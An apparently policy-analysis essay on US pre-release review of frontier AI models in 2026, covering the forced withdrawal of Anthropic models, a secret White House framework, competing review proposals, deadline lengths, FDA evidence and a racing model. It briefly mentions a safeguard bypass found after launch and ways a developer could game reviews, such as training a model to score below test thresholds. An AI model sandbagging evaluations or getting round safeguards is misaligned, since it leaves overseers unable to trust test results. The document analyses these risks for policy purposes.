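Security also suffered, because partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in important software all lost access for at least two weeks. OpenAI similarly complained that its own limited launch kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. Meanwhile, attackers could keep using the older models that Anthropic says were capable of the same exploit.

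The benefit is easiest to see for Fable, where Anthropic closed a specific gap. But engineers can train a classifier while a model is running, so switching the model off helped only if the bypass was so dangerous that each extra day online mattered. The government presumably thought it was, but its technical reasons aren't public, and Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

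The discovery also came from another company after launch, even though government testers had worked on the safeguards for weeks. This is a stronger argument for being able to act on a released model than for a longer review before release. With GPT-5.6, officials stepped in before the public had the model, so no existing customer lost a service, and testers worked during the wait. This approach is better in principle, but whether it justified a 13-day delay depends on what the testers found.

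### A framework that few people can read

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model as open questions. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

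Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that cheaper open models would be exempt. If that is right, the exemption is strange. A capability threshold already leaves out models that are bad at hacking, so a separate exemption would matter only for a cheap open model that was good at it. Review before release matters most for that kind of model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

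In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. The White House had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered, who could see it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

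Conner's question about foreign governments bears on testing by US allies. Companies had worried in May that the draft order would interfere with that testing. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK institute. It did not explain the decision, and nobody can check whether the framework played a part.

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers would learn what officials worry about most. But the White House could publish the review procedure, including how long a review lasts, who decides, what happens when it runs late and how a company can object, without revealing the tests.

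Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a smooth launch followed a thorough review, a brief one or none. They also can't compare how officials treat different companies.

### Is this a license?

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. For Anthropic this was almost literally true, because the June 12 letter required the company to get a license before foreigners could use its models. The order's disclaimer didn't prevent this, since Lutnick relied on export-control law. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that this raised legal questions because it stretched rules about transferring sensitive technology to cover the mere use of an AI model. Those questions remain open because Anthropic obeyed while disputing the decision, and Commerce lifted the controls within weeks.

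OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company was under no order and said it had limited its launch in response to a request, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's compulsory withdrawal. But when OpenAI agreed, its main rival's best models had been offline for almost two weeks with no return date. After June 12, an American developer could easily have estimated that refusing a White House request carried more than a 7.7% chance of a forced withdrawal, the level at which waiting became worthwhile in the European example.

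The administration denies that companies need its permission to release models. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that OpenAI had the "green light", a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted". The official added that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing or meetings are voluntary. This accurately describes Executive Order 14409. It is also formally true of GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could have launched it in June without violating the order.

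It doesn't fit what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, and it is hard to reconcile with officials approving OpenAI's first customers one by one. A company that knows the government can shut its model down on a Friday evening will treat a request as nearly a requirement. The government gets much of the control a licensing agency would have, at least over companies that believe it would use export controls again.

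Developers don't get the protections that normally come with a license, which are a stated standard to meet, a deadline and a right to appeal. Romney's 2024 bill would have provided all three, even though it went further by letting officials ban a model outright. People who want stricter safety rules also have reason to be dissatisfied, because the order doesn't require officials to intervene the next time a dangerous model is ready. Anthropic argued on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

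## June to August 2026: What should happen when a review is unfinished

Anthropic had published a plan for such a process on June 10, two days before the government's directive. OpenAI, the head of Google DeepMind and two policy groups also published plans that summer. Under all of these plans, someone other than the developer would test frontier models. The plans differ most on what should happen if the testers haven't finished when the developer wants to launch.

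### The developers' answers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on June 2, the day Trump signed his executive order. It proposed requiring a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models, once CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

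Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty. Lapse rules usually let the reviewer object, but this one would not. Once CAISI finished its evaluation, the developer could release the model even if the findings were alarming.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggested treating an unfinished evaluation as a possible violation by the developer. An agency could act in four situations:

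- the developer hadn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations
- the outside evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough
- the evaluator didn't have enough time or access to do the work properly
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards on

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. A developer that launched too early would therefore mainly risk having its next release blocked, which could still be a serious threat. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, observe that drug companies earn the most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has strong reasons to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. AI developers,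 which replace their models every few months, are probably in a similar position.

In February, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which needed more time for experiments. If Anthropic's proposed condition about time had been law and Apollo's evaluation had been required, an agency might have called that launch a violation. But Anthropic gave no figure for how much time is enough. Its proposal would also have the evaluator review the developer's latest risk report, which might be up to six months old, so a new model could apparently reach the public before the evaluator had assessed it.

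Anthropic presented all this as a set of options and said governments could start with something lighter. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gave a firmer account, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency that could block releases from the first day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei did want the government to be able to block or reverse releases, and he compared this role to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft.

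On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of reviewer in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI industry would provide most of its funding. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or had open weights.

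In the voluntary stage, a developer whose review was unfinished could release the model anyway. In the compulsory stage, an unreviewed model wouldn't have passed, so it would presumably have to wait. But the 30 days might instead become a deadline for the standards body, after which the developer could release the model. Hassabis didn't address this.

Hassabis's idea quickly attracted support, including from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. That would have been fast, because no public or private institution had yet done such work at scale, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy pointed out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

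### The policy groups' answers

In his August memo for Third Way, Sexton proposed a compulsory review, by either CAISI or licensed private auditors, and a ban on releasing any model that failed it. He wanted every decision to block or release a model to have a time limit and to be as reversible as possible. A time limit stops a ban from continuing by default, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is still waiting for review. Sexton also wanted defenders of critical infrastructure to get each model first, which suggests a compromise in which they could use a model before its review is finished while everyone else waits.

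He found a gap in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. But the bill wouldn't require anyone to decide before a launch whether to block it, so a late audit wouldn't delay the launch.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, went furthest in proposing that developers wait. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* listed testing before public release among the minimum conditions for any federal law. ARI's full plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would send government examiners into each large developer, much as the Federal Reserve keeps teams at the biggest banks. The examiners would check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the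 framework met federal standards. If they and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the company would halt further development or deployment until they resolved the dispute.

ARI would also let senior officials stop a model immediately in an emergency. That order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, whereas in an ordinary dispute delay would hurt the developer.

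| Proposal | What the developer needs before release | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A finished CAISI evaluation, whatever the result | It waits until the deadline, then may release |
| Anthropic | No approval | An agency may seek penalties, including a ban on its next models |
| Hassabis, voluntary stage | Nothing | It may release |
| Hassabis, compulsory stage | A pass from the standards body | Not specified |
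| Third Way (Sexton) | A successful review | Not specified |
| ARI | Testing, and safeguards that meet federal standards | It halts while a safeguard is in dispute, but the examination itself has no deadline |

### Five developers and one reviewer

A hypothetical example shows how much the last column matters. Suppose five developers each release a model every 60 days, with launches evenly spaced so that a new model arrives every 12 days. One reviewer can examine two models at once and needs 45 days for each.

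Models arriving in a year: 5 × 365/60 ≈ 30

Models the reviewer can finish: 2 × 365/45 ≈ 16

Under a completion gate, the first two models are released 45 days after their developers submit them. But two more arrive every 24 days, and the reviewer takes 45 days to clear a pair, so each pair waits 21 days longer than the pair before it. A model that arrives at the end of the first year waits almost another year.

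In practice, a developer would withdraw an outdated model from the queue and submit a newer one. The five companies would share about 16 reviews a year, so each could release a model every 16 weeks instead of every 60 days. The size of the reviewer's staff would determine how often the whole industry could release models. Some people would welcome a slower pace, but nobody would have chosen this one, and harmless models would wait as long as dangerous ones.

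Under a 30-day time gate, every model is released on day 30. Each review takes 45 days, so none is finished by then. At release, about 16 of the year's models are two-thirds of the way through a review, and the reviewer hasn't started on the other 14. The delay is useful only if the developer or another evaluator uses those 30 days.

A 30-day lapse rule gives the same release dates in this example, but the reviewer can object if it has already found something serious partway through a review. It has no findings to support an objection to the 14 models it hasn't started reviewing.

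If the reviewer can extend the 30 days once, by another 30, it can finish about 16 reviews before release, as long as it starts each one within 15 days of the model's arrival. The other 14 models are released unreviewed after 60 days, which is twice the wait under the simple lapse rule with no gain in safety. If the reviewer could keep extending the deadline, the rule would become a completion gate.

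| Rule | Wait before release | Reviews finished before release, per year | Models released without a finished review, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion gate | 45 days at first, almost a year for models arriving at the end of the first year | About 16 | None |
| 30-day time gate | 30 days | None | About 30 |
| 30-day lapse rule | 30 days, unless the reviewer objects | None | Up to 30 |
| 30 days with one 30-day extension | 45 to 60 days | About 16 | About 14 |

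The example is deliberately harsh, since the reviewer has about half the capacity it needs and the 30-day deadline is shorter than a review. Evaluators in 2025 often had far less than 45 days, but they left work undone, so a rule requiring finished reviews could easily produce a similar queue.

### The case against automatic release

Khan's (2026) critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same title as OpenAI's plan. It called the lapse clause the plan's main weakness. CAISI would have the least influence when it had the most work. Safety rules normally keep a product off the market until someone has checked it, but under OpenAI's plan, the model would be released if the agency were too overworked to finish its review.

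The example supports this if the deadline is long enough for a full review. With a 45-day lapse rule and two developers, the reviewer would receive about 12 models a year and could finish every review on time. With all five developers, about half the models would be released without a finished review. The same rule would therefore protect the public much less in a busy year.

A lapse rule can also change developers' incentives. Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product until a regulator has judged the tests. Carpenter and Ezell expect companies to test more under this system than they otherwise would, because the regulator sets a higher bar. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, since a regulator that trusts them may approve their products sooner. But under a lapse rule, a developer that expects bad results gains from a slow review. It could answer questions late, or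 submit several versions at once so that the reviewer runs out of time. A lawmaker could prevent some of this by starting the clock only when the reviewer has working access and complete documents, and by pausing it whenever the developer owes an answer.

Some people who care about catastrophic risk defend OpenAI's plan. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz thought it hard to object to a compulsory, time-limited evaluation that could not block a release, because it would produce information without noticeably slowing anyone down. If the results came back "flashing red", he expected the government to find a way to act and the major labs to heed the warning.

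Ten days after OpenAI published its plan, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which supports his prediction that the government would find a way to act on alarming results. It is much less reassuring about missing results, because if CAISI hasn't finished its review by the deadline, it may have no warning to give. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, but Khan pointed out that a lawsuit after a biological attack can't undo the attack.

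### The case for a deadline

Without a deadline, officials can stop a product without ever refusing it, simply by continuing to ask for more information. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. It points to China, where a registration duty that was supposed to be light turned into licensing. Regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its political content.

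The open-ended restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June showed that the danger isn't limited to China. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wanted a maximum period, with release as the default when it ends. To hold a model longer, officials would have to name the legal power they were using and explain why.

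Even people who want a stronger regulator worry about slow ones. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and fears that AI will help design more drugs than the process can handle. He was arguing for faster drug approvals, not weaker AI reviews, but an agency that reviews AI models could also be overloaded, especially since AI is speeding up the work of the companies that submit them.

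The argument for a deadline is strongest when officials are abusing their power or can't get organized, and weaker when they are investigating a real problem. A single fixed deadline treats these cases alike. OpenAI's phrase "other constraints" is broad enough to cover a review that is late because the testers found something strange.

A better rule would depend on why the review is late. If the developer withheld access, the review deadline should be paused. If testers have found a specific problem, they should get a limited extension to resolve it. If the reviewer hasn't started and can't start soon, more waiting does little good, and the developer has a reasonable claim to go ahead with the release.

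It should also matter whether the developer can withdraw the model. A legislature could reasonably require a finished review before a company publishes a model's weights, but allow automatic release for a model that stays on the company's servers, provided officials could keep reviewing it and restrict it afterwards. OpenAI's lapse clause doesn't make this distinction.

### Getting more reviews done

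The simplest remedy is to give the reviewer enough capacity. Khan suggested matching its funding to the number of evaluations it has to do. In the example, a reviewer able to handle four models at once could finish about 32 a year, and every model would be ready on day 45.

This would still leave little spare capacity. If all five developers submitted on the same day, the reviewer would start on four, and the fifth model wouldn't be ready until day 90. Companies sometimes launch close together to compete for attention, so a reviewer funded for the average year would fall behind in a busy month.

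Money for more reviewers shouldn't be hard to find. Ten days of sales from the hypothetical model that brings in $10 million a day would cover the $100 million a year that Third Way wants for CAISI. A developer that delays a new model doesn't lose all of that model's sales, because customers may keep paying for the old one. Even so, if the wait for reviews were long, the industry would probably do better by paying for more reviewers.

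Finding experts is harder. Khan thought the tests would be fairly cheap to run, and the main costs would be secure computing for classified work and experts, whom AI companies can pay much more. Special hiring powers can help an agency recruit faster, but they don't close the pay gap. Many of the best candidates also come from the companies they would be judging, so she wanted rules on conflicts of interest and on moving between the agency and those companies.

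Industry funding also creates a conflict of interest. Nguyen and colleagues compared it to the funding of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies took money from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the standards that define "safe". They would also tie long-term funding to guaranteed model access, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw the money or the access. ARI would pass developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a private examiner's income could come from one company.

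The reviewer could also examine fewer models. OpenAI proposes limiting compulsory evaluations to the most capable models and setting thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. If only every second model in the example crossed the threshold, about 15 would need review each year, and the original reviewer could finish each one in 45 days. This costs much less than doubling the staff, but someone has to decide whether an update is minor before anyone has tested it properly. A developer might also divide a large improvement into several small ones, each just below the threshold. The reviewer could prevent that by comparing each version with the last one it examined, rather than the last one the company released.

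Khan and ARI disagreed about whether the government could do all this itself. Khan thought government staff could evaluate the models of roughly five frontier developers, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new industry of private auditors. ARI also wanted government examiners at first, but expected that there would eventually be more examinations than they could handle, however skilled they were. In the example, five developers produce 30 models a year, so the number of companies is a poor guide to the workload. Khan acknowledged that more versions and more internal use could add to the work, and thought a mix of public and private reviewers was reasonable.

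ARI's plan would add private examiners only in fields where the regulator had certified that there were enough of them. Two examiners would review each kind of risk. The developer would pick one, and the government would initially serve as the other, then later choose a private examiner to take its place. This could reduce the government's workload without letting the developer choose all its own examiners. But two examinations of each risk take more work than one, so private examiners would shorten the queue only if there were plenty of them.

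### Who may make a developer wait longer

If a reviewer can extend its deadline only for reviews it has started, about 16 models in the example wait 45 to 60 days and the other 14 are released on day 30. The reviewer can choose the 16 models that look most dangerous, which is better than examining them in the order they arrived. But at $10 million a day, the developer of a chosen model would lose up to $150 million in sales from 15 extra days of waiting, or up to $300 million from 30, and could fairly ask why its rival's model was not chosen.

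Anthropic would require the agency to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. De Mooy would limit the possible decisions to a published list: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Each decision would need written reasons, and a developer could appeal to a different authority. Under these rules, an unfinished review would no longer be enough to keep a model off the market indefinitely.

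Anthropic also offered a stricter option, under which the agency could act only on the four violations and never on its own judgment of how dangerous a model is. This would make favoritism harder, because it is easier to establish whether an evaluator had enough time than whether a model might cause a catastrophe. But it would probably also have prevented officials from acting in June, when they relied on a report from Amazon rather than an evaluator's finding. Anthropic might consider that a benefit. If Amazon had found something much worse, though, the agency would have had to wait until a risk assessment or an evaluator confirmed it.

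Another of Anthropic's options restricts the agency less but still lets courts check it. The agency would have to sue to get a fine or a ban, with a faster procedure or a temporary order available if a catastrophe was imminent. This protects developers well against a hostile official, but a lawsuit that takes months can't delay a launch planned for next week unless the court first grants a temporary order.

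ARI would let an emergency order take effect first and have the court examine it afterwards. The government would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. That evidence may be hard to produce before testing is finished, so the power works better against a danger someone has already found than against a model nobody has examined. If the court hadn't ruled by a fixed date, the order would lapse and the developer could go ahead.

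## Summer 2026: How long a review period should last

Trump's order and Hassabis's plan both set a review period of up to 30 days, while OpenAI would leave the length to Congress. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days that autumn, but for a different kind of wait. An obvious objection is that any specific number of days is arbitrary.

### Where 14, 30 and 90 days came from

The history of Trump's order gives the objection some support. The draft he declined to sign in May, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, gave no reason for choosing 90 days. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order* says companies pushed for 14 days instead, also without giving a reason.

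David Sacks gave a public reason for 30 days. In a post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he wrote that labs could now comply "without delaying new model releases". He had secured the shorter period, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). His reason doesn't address how much testers can do in a month. WIRED reported that officials were supposed to use the time to find and address vulnerabilities, but nobody publicly explained why that should take 30 days.

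*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier* preferred 30 days because 90 is "more than an entire product cycle". The comparison with the product cycle is roughly right, since R&D World (2026) cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. But a 90-day wait doesn't have to make releases less frequent. If reviewers can work on several models at once, a company that finishes a model every 49 days can still release one every 49 days. Each model would be 90 days old at launch, so the public would be almost two generations behind the lab.

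As a share of that gap, 30 days in 2026 is a slightly longer wait than 90 days would have been in 2023 (61% compared with 53%). But releasing models more often doesn't make the tests any quicker.

Published reviews give a rough idea of how long testing takes. METR spent two to three weeks on each of OpenAI's models in the second half of 2025 and left work undone. SecureBio took 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. The EU's Code of Practice gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example. So 14 days would have been too short for several of these reviews, and 30 would have been enough for the kind of review evaluators already do, though probably not for the new experiments Apollo wanted to design for Claude Opus 4.6. A month is therefore defensible, although Sacks didn't make this argument for it.

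Trump's order doesn't guarantee defenders any time, but there is some evidence about what they can do in a month. R&D World reported that in the first month of testing with Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Roughly 50 partners together found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws. Repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it, so many of those 10,000 may have taken more than a month to fix.

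### One number for very different models

Suppose reviewers receive ten models in a year. Nine are minor updates that each take 10 days to test, and one is a large jump in ability that takes 70 days. If every model waits 30 days, the minor updates wait a combined 180 days after their tests are finished, and the one model that might be dangerous is released with 40 days of testing still to do.

No single review period suits both kinds of model. A 90-day period would let testers finish everything, but the ten models would spend a combined 740 days waiting unnecessarily. At the $10 million a day used in earlier examples, that is up to $7.4 billion in lost sales, and users would also get the improvements later.

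A short period can also give false comfort. A company could truthfully announce that its model had completed the government's 30-day review period when testers were less than halfway through their work. Customers would probably take this to mean that the government had checked the model.

This objection is serious, but it proves less than it seems to. A town can't show that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is better than 29 or 31, but it still has good reasons not to choose 80. Drivers know the limit in advance, and the police can check their speed with a radar gun. Likewise, a company can schedule its launch around a review period, and a journalist can check whether it waited just by comparing the date reviewers got the model with the date the public did. Nobody has to agree first on what counts as a good enough test result, which is an advantage when results are as hard to interpret as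 METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed period also limits favoritism. If every covered model has to wait the same number of days, officials can't punish a company by holding its model for longer, though they could still decide unfairly which models are covered. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the NSA director's discretion over which models to examine could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Senator Warner said he would watch for attempts to use the testing partnerships to pressure companies into changing their products for partisan reasons.

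Developers can't shorten a fixed review period by choosing easier tests or pressing evaluators for a quick answer, but they can start it before the model is finished. METR had been testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for a week before it learned which version was final. That week would have been half of a 14-day period, though there is no sign that OpenAI was trying to use up METR's time.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

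The closest evidence comes from medicine. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. In return, the agency promises to decide on 90% of applications for priority drugs within six months and 90% of others within ten months (twelve before 1997). A drug doesn't go on sale automatically if the FDA is late, but the agency risks losing some of the fees.

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* with Zucker and Avorn in 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a safety problem as severe if the drug later left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. They first reported such problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the rest.

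The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the study's numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In the study, fewer than a third of the drugs were in that group, so the two sides apparently disagreed even about which drugs were approved close to the deadline.

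Carpenter admitted his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but he said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. These are about 13 and 11 drugs, so moving a handful of them would change the result noticeably.

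Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data and first checked whether the deadlines affected when the FDA acted. For priority drugs submitted under the new system, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, just before the deadline, as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak existed before the deadlines, and when the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their peak moved too. These patterns are hard to explain without the deadlines.

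They then looked at what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were about 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal about 6.9 times as high. Both estimates are very uncertain. The published standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

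The team suspected that reviewers were rushing the last steps. FDA staff had told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and led to a "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee.

Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushes. The team compared drugs that were alike in other respects, but that can't remove differences nobody recorded. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 analysis omitted obvious confounding factors and contained clear data errors, and that after correcting these the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a stake in the answer, as Carpenter did.

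*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. The time of year doesn't affect how hard a drug is to review, so this pattern makes haste a more likely explanation, although it doesn't settle the dispute about the FDA's formal deadlines.

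Deadlines also had benefits. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, so patients got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that the overall effect of the deadlines might have been good.

### How much of this applies to AI

The drug studies are about deadlines for reviewers, so they are stronger evidence against tight lapse rules than against a time gate, which sets no deadline for officials. In practice, though, a time gate can also create a deadline. If a developer is going to launch on day 30, an evaluator who wants to influence the launch has to finish by then.

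A lapse rule could also do more damage than the FDA's deadlines. An FDA reviewer who wasn't satisfied could miss the deadline, and the drug would stay off the market. Under a lapse rule, the developer could release the model once the deadline passed, even if the reviewer wasn't satisfied.

Under a deadline, the work most likely to suffer is whatever comes last. For drugs, this was the label and the advisers' meeting. For AI models, it is usually fixing a problem and testing the fix, as in SecureBio's review. But the size of the effect for drugs can't be applied to AI, because FDA reviewers have months to study finished clinical trials, while AI evaluators run their own tests in weeks on a model that may still be changing. Nobody has yet compared the later safety records of AI models that had short reviews with those of models that had long ones.

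### Better clocks

One alternative is to make the period depend on how much more capable a model is than earlier ones. Sacks described a simple version, saying that the people negotiating the order had agreed it should cover only "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", so a minor update wouldn't need a review. A regulator could use a finer scale. Reviewers would spend the first few days running a standard set of tests, compare the results with those of the last model they had fully reviewed, and set a period of, say, 10, 30 or 70 days.

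But reviewers have to judge the size of the jump before they have studied the model. In the ten-model example, if they mistook the large jump for a minor update, the model would be released after 10 days with 60 days of testing left, which is worse than under a flat 30-day period. A capability score could also miss a model that is no more capable than its predecessor but refuses fewer dangerous requests. When the first tests are unclear, the model should therefore get the longer period.

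Another option is to pause the review period while the reviewer waits for something from the developer. Suppose reviewers get a model on March 1 under a 30-day rule. If they ask for a version without safeguards on March 10 and receive it on March 19, the period would end on April 9 instead of March 31. This removes the developer's reason to answer slowly, but it gives an overworked reviewer a reason to keep asking questions. Carpenter and colleagues describe something similar at the FDA, where rejecting a drug before the deadline often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. It would help to publish a list of what the developer must supply and pause the period only for items on that list.

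If the review clock can be stopped, the rules also need to cover new versions of the model. Restarting the clock after every change would penalize developers for fixing problems. OpenAI gave SecureBio corrected versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6, and a new 30-day review would have delayed the launch from November 17 to December 6. OpenAI could have avoided that delay by leaving the flaw alone. It would be better to add only enough time to repeat the tests that the fix affects, which took SecureBio a week.

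A rule can also combine a minimum period with a completion gate, so that a model waits for whichever takes longer. With a 14-day minimum, each minor update in the example would wait 14 days and the large jump would wait 70. The minimum guarantees outsiders and defenders some time, and developers gain nothing by rushing a test that would have finished within it.

| Rule for the ten models | Combined days spent waiting after tests are finished | Days of testing left when the large jump is released |
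|---|---|---|
| 14 days for every model | 36 | 56 |
| 30 days for every model | 180 | 40 |
| 90 days for every model | 740 | 0 |
| 10 or 70 days, with every model judged correctly | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 70 days, with the large jump mistaken for a minor update | 0 | 60 |
| At least 14 days, and finished tests | 36 | 0 |

The combined rule does well here partly because the example assumes that reviewers always have time to start and that everyone can tell when testing is finished. With too few reviewers, it would produce the same queue as any other completion gate. According to the Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen and colleagues suggested spreading drug approvals more evenly, or putting some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. Either approach could help an AI regulator when many model reviews end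 in the same week.

Finally, lawmakers could start with a rough estimate of how long reviews should last and require the regulator to revise it. Reviewers would record when they received each model, when they found each serious problem and when they confirmed the fix. Suppose they finished 18 of the first 20 reviews by day 26, and the other two took 50 and 65 days. A 30-day period would then be long enough for nine reviews in ten, and the regulator could look for early signs that a model would need longer.

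This works only if some testing continues after release. If every review stops on day 30, the records will never contain a problem found on day 40, and 30 days will always look long enough. Carpenter and his critics had evidence to argue about because the FDA tracks warnings and withdrawals for years after it approves a drug. An AI regulator would need similar records, including the dates of each review.

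## August to December 2026: The objection from competition

A developer could accept every improvement to the review clock and still object that its rivals won't wait. In August 2026 that objection became a public quarrel. On *All-In*, a podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting a world in which only it and the US government decide who gets very powerful AI. Sacks called the company's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules only it could easily follow. Amodei, who generally avoids social media (Ma, 2026), answered that weekend in a long post on X.

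The debate mixed up four claims that need different evidence: a developer that waits alone loses to its rivals, a country that waits loses to China, reviews protect big developers from smaller competitors, and delay keeps useful products from the public.

### Waiting alone

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. In it, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

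A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

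s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1

With μ and enmity (e) both set to 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two competing teams take full precautions.

Now add a rule that asks for a safety level of 0.9 in the two-team race.

| Safety levels | Careful team wins | Careful team wins and its AI is safe | Disaster |
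|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams at 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Careful team at 0.9, rival still at 0.5 | 18% | 16% | 43% |
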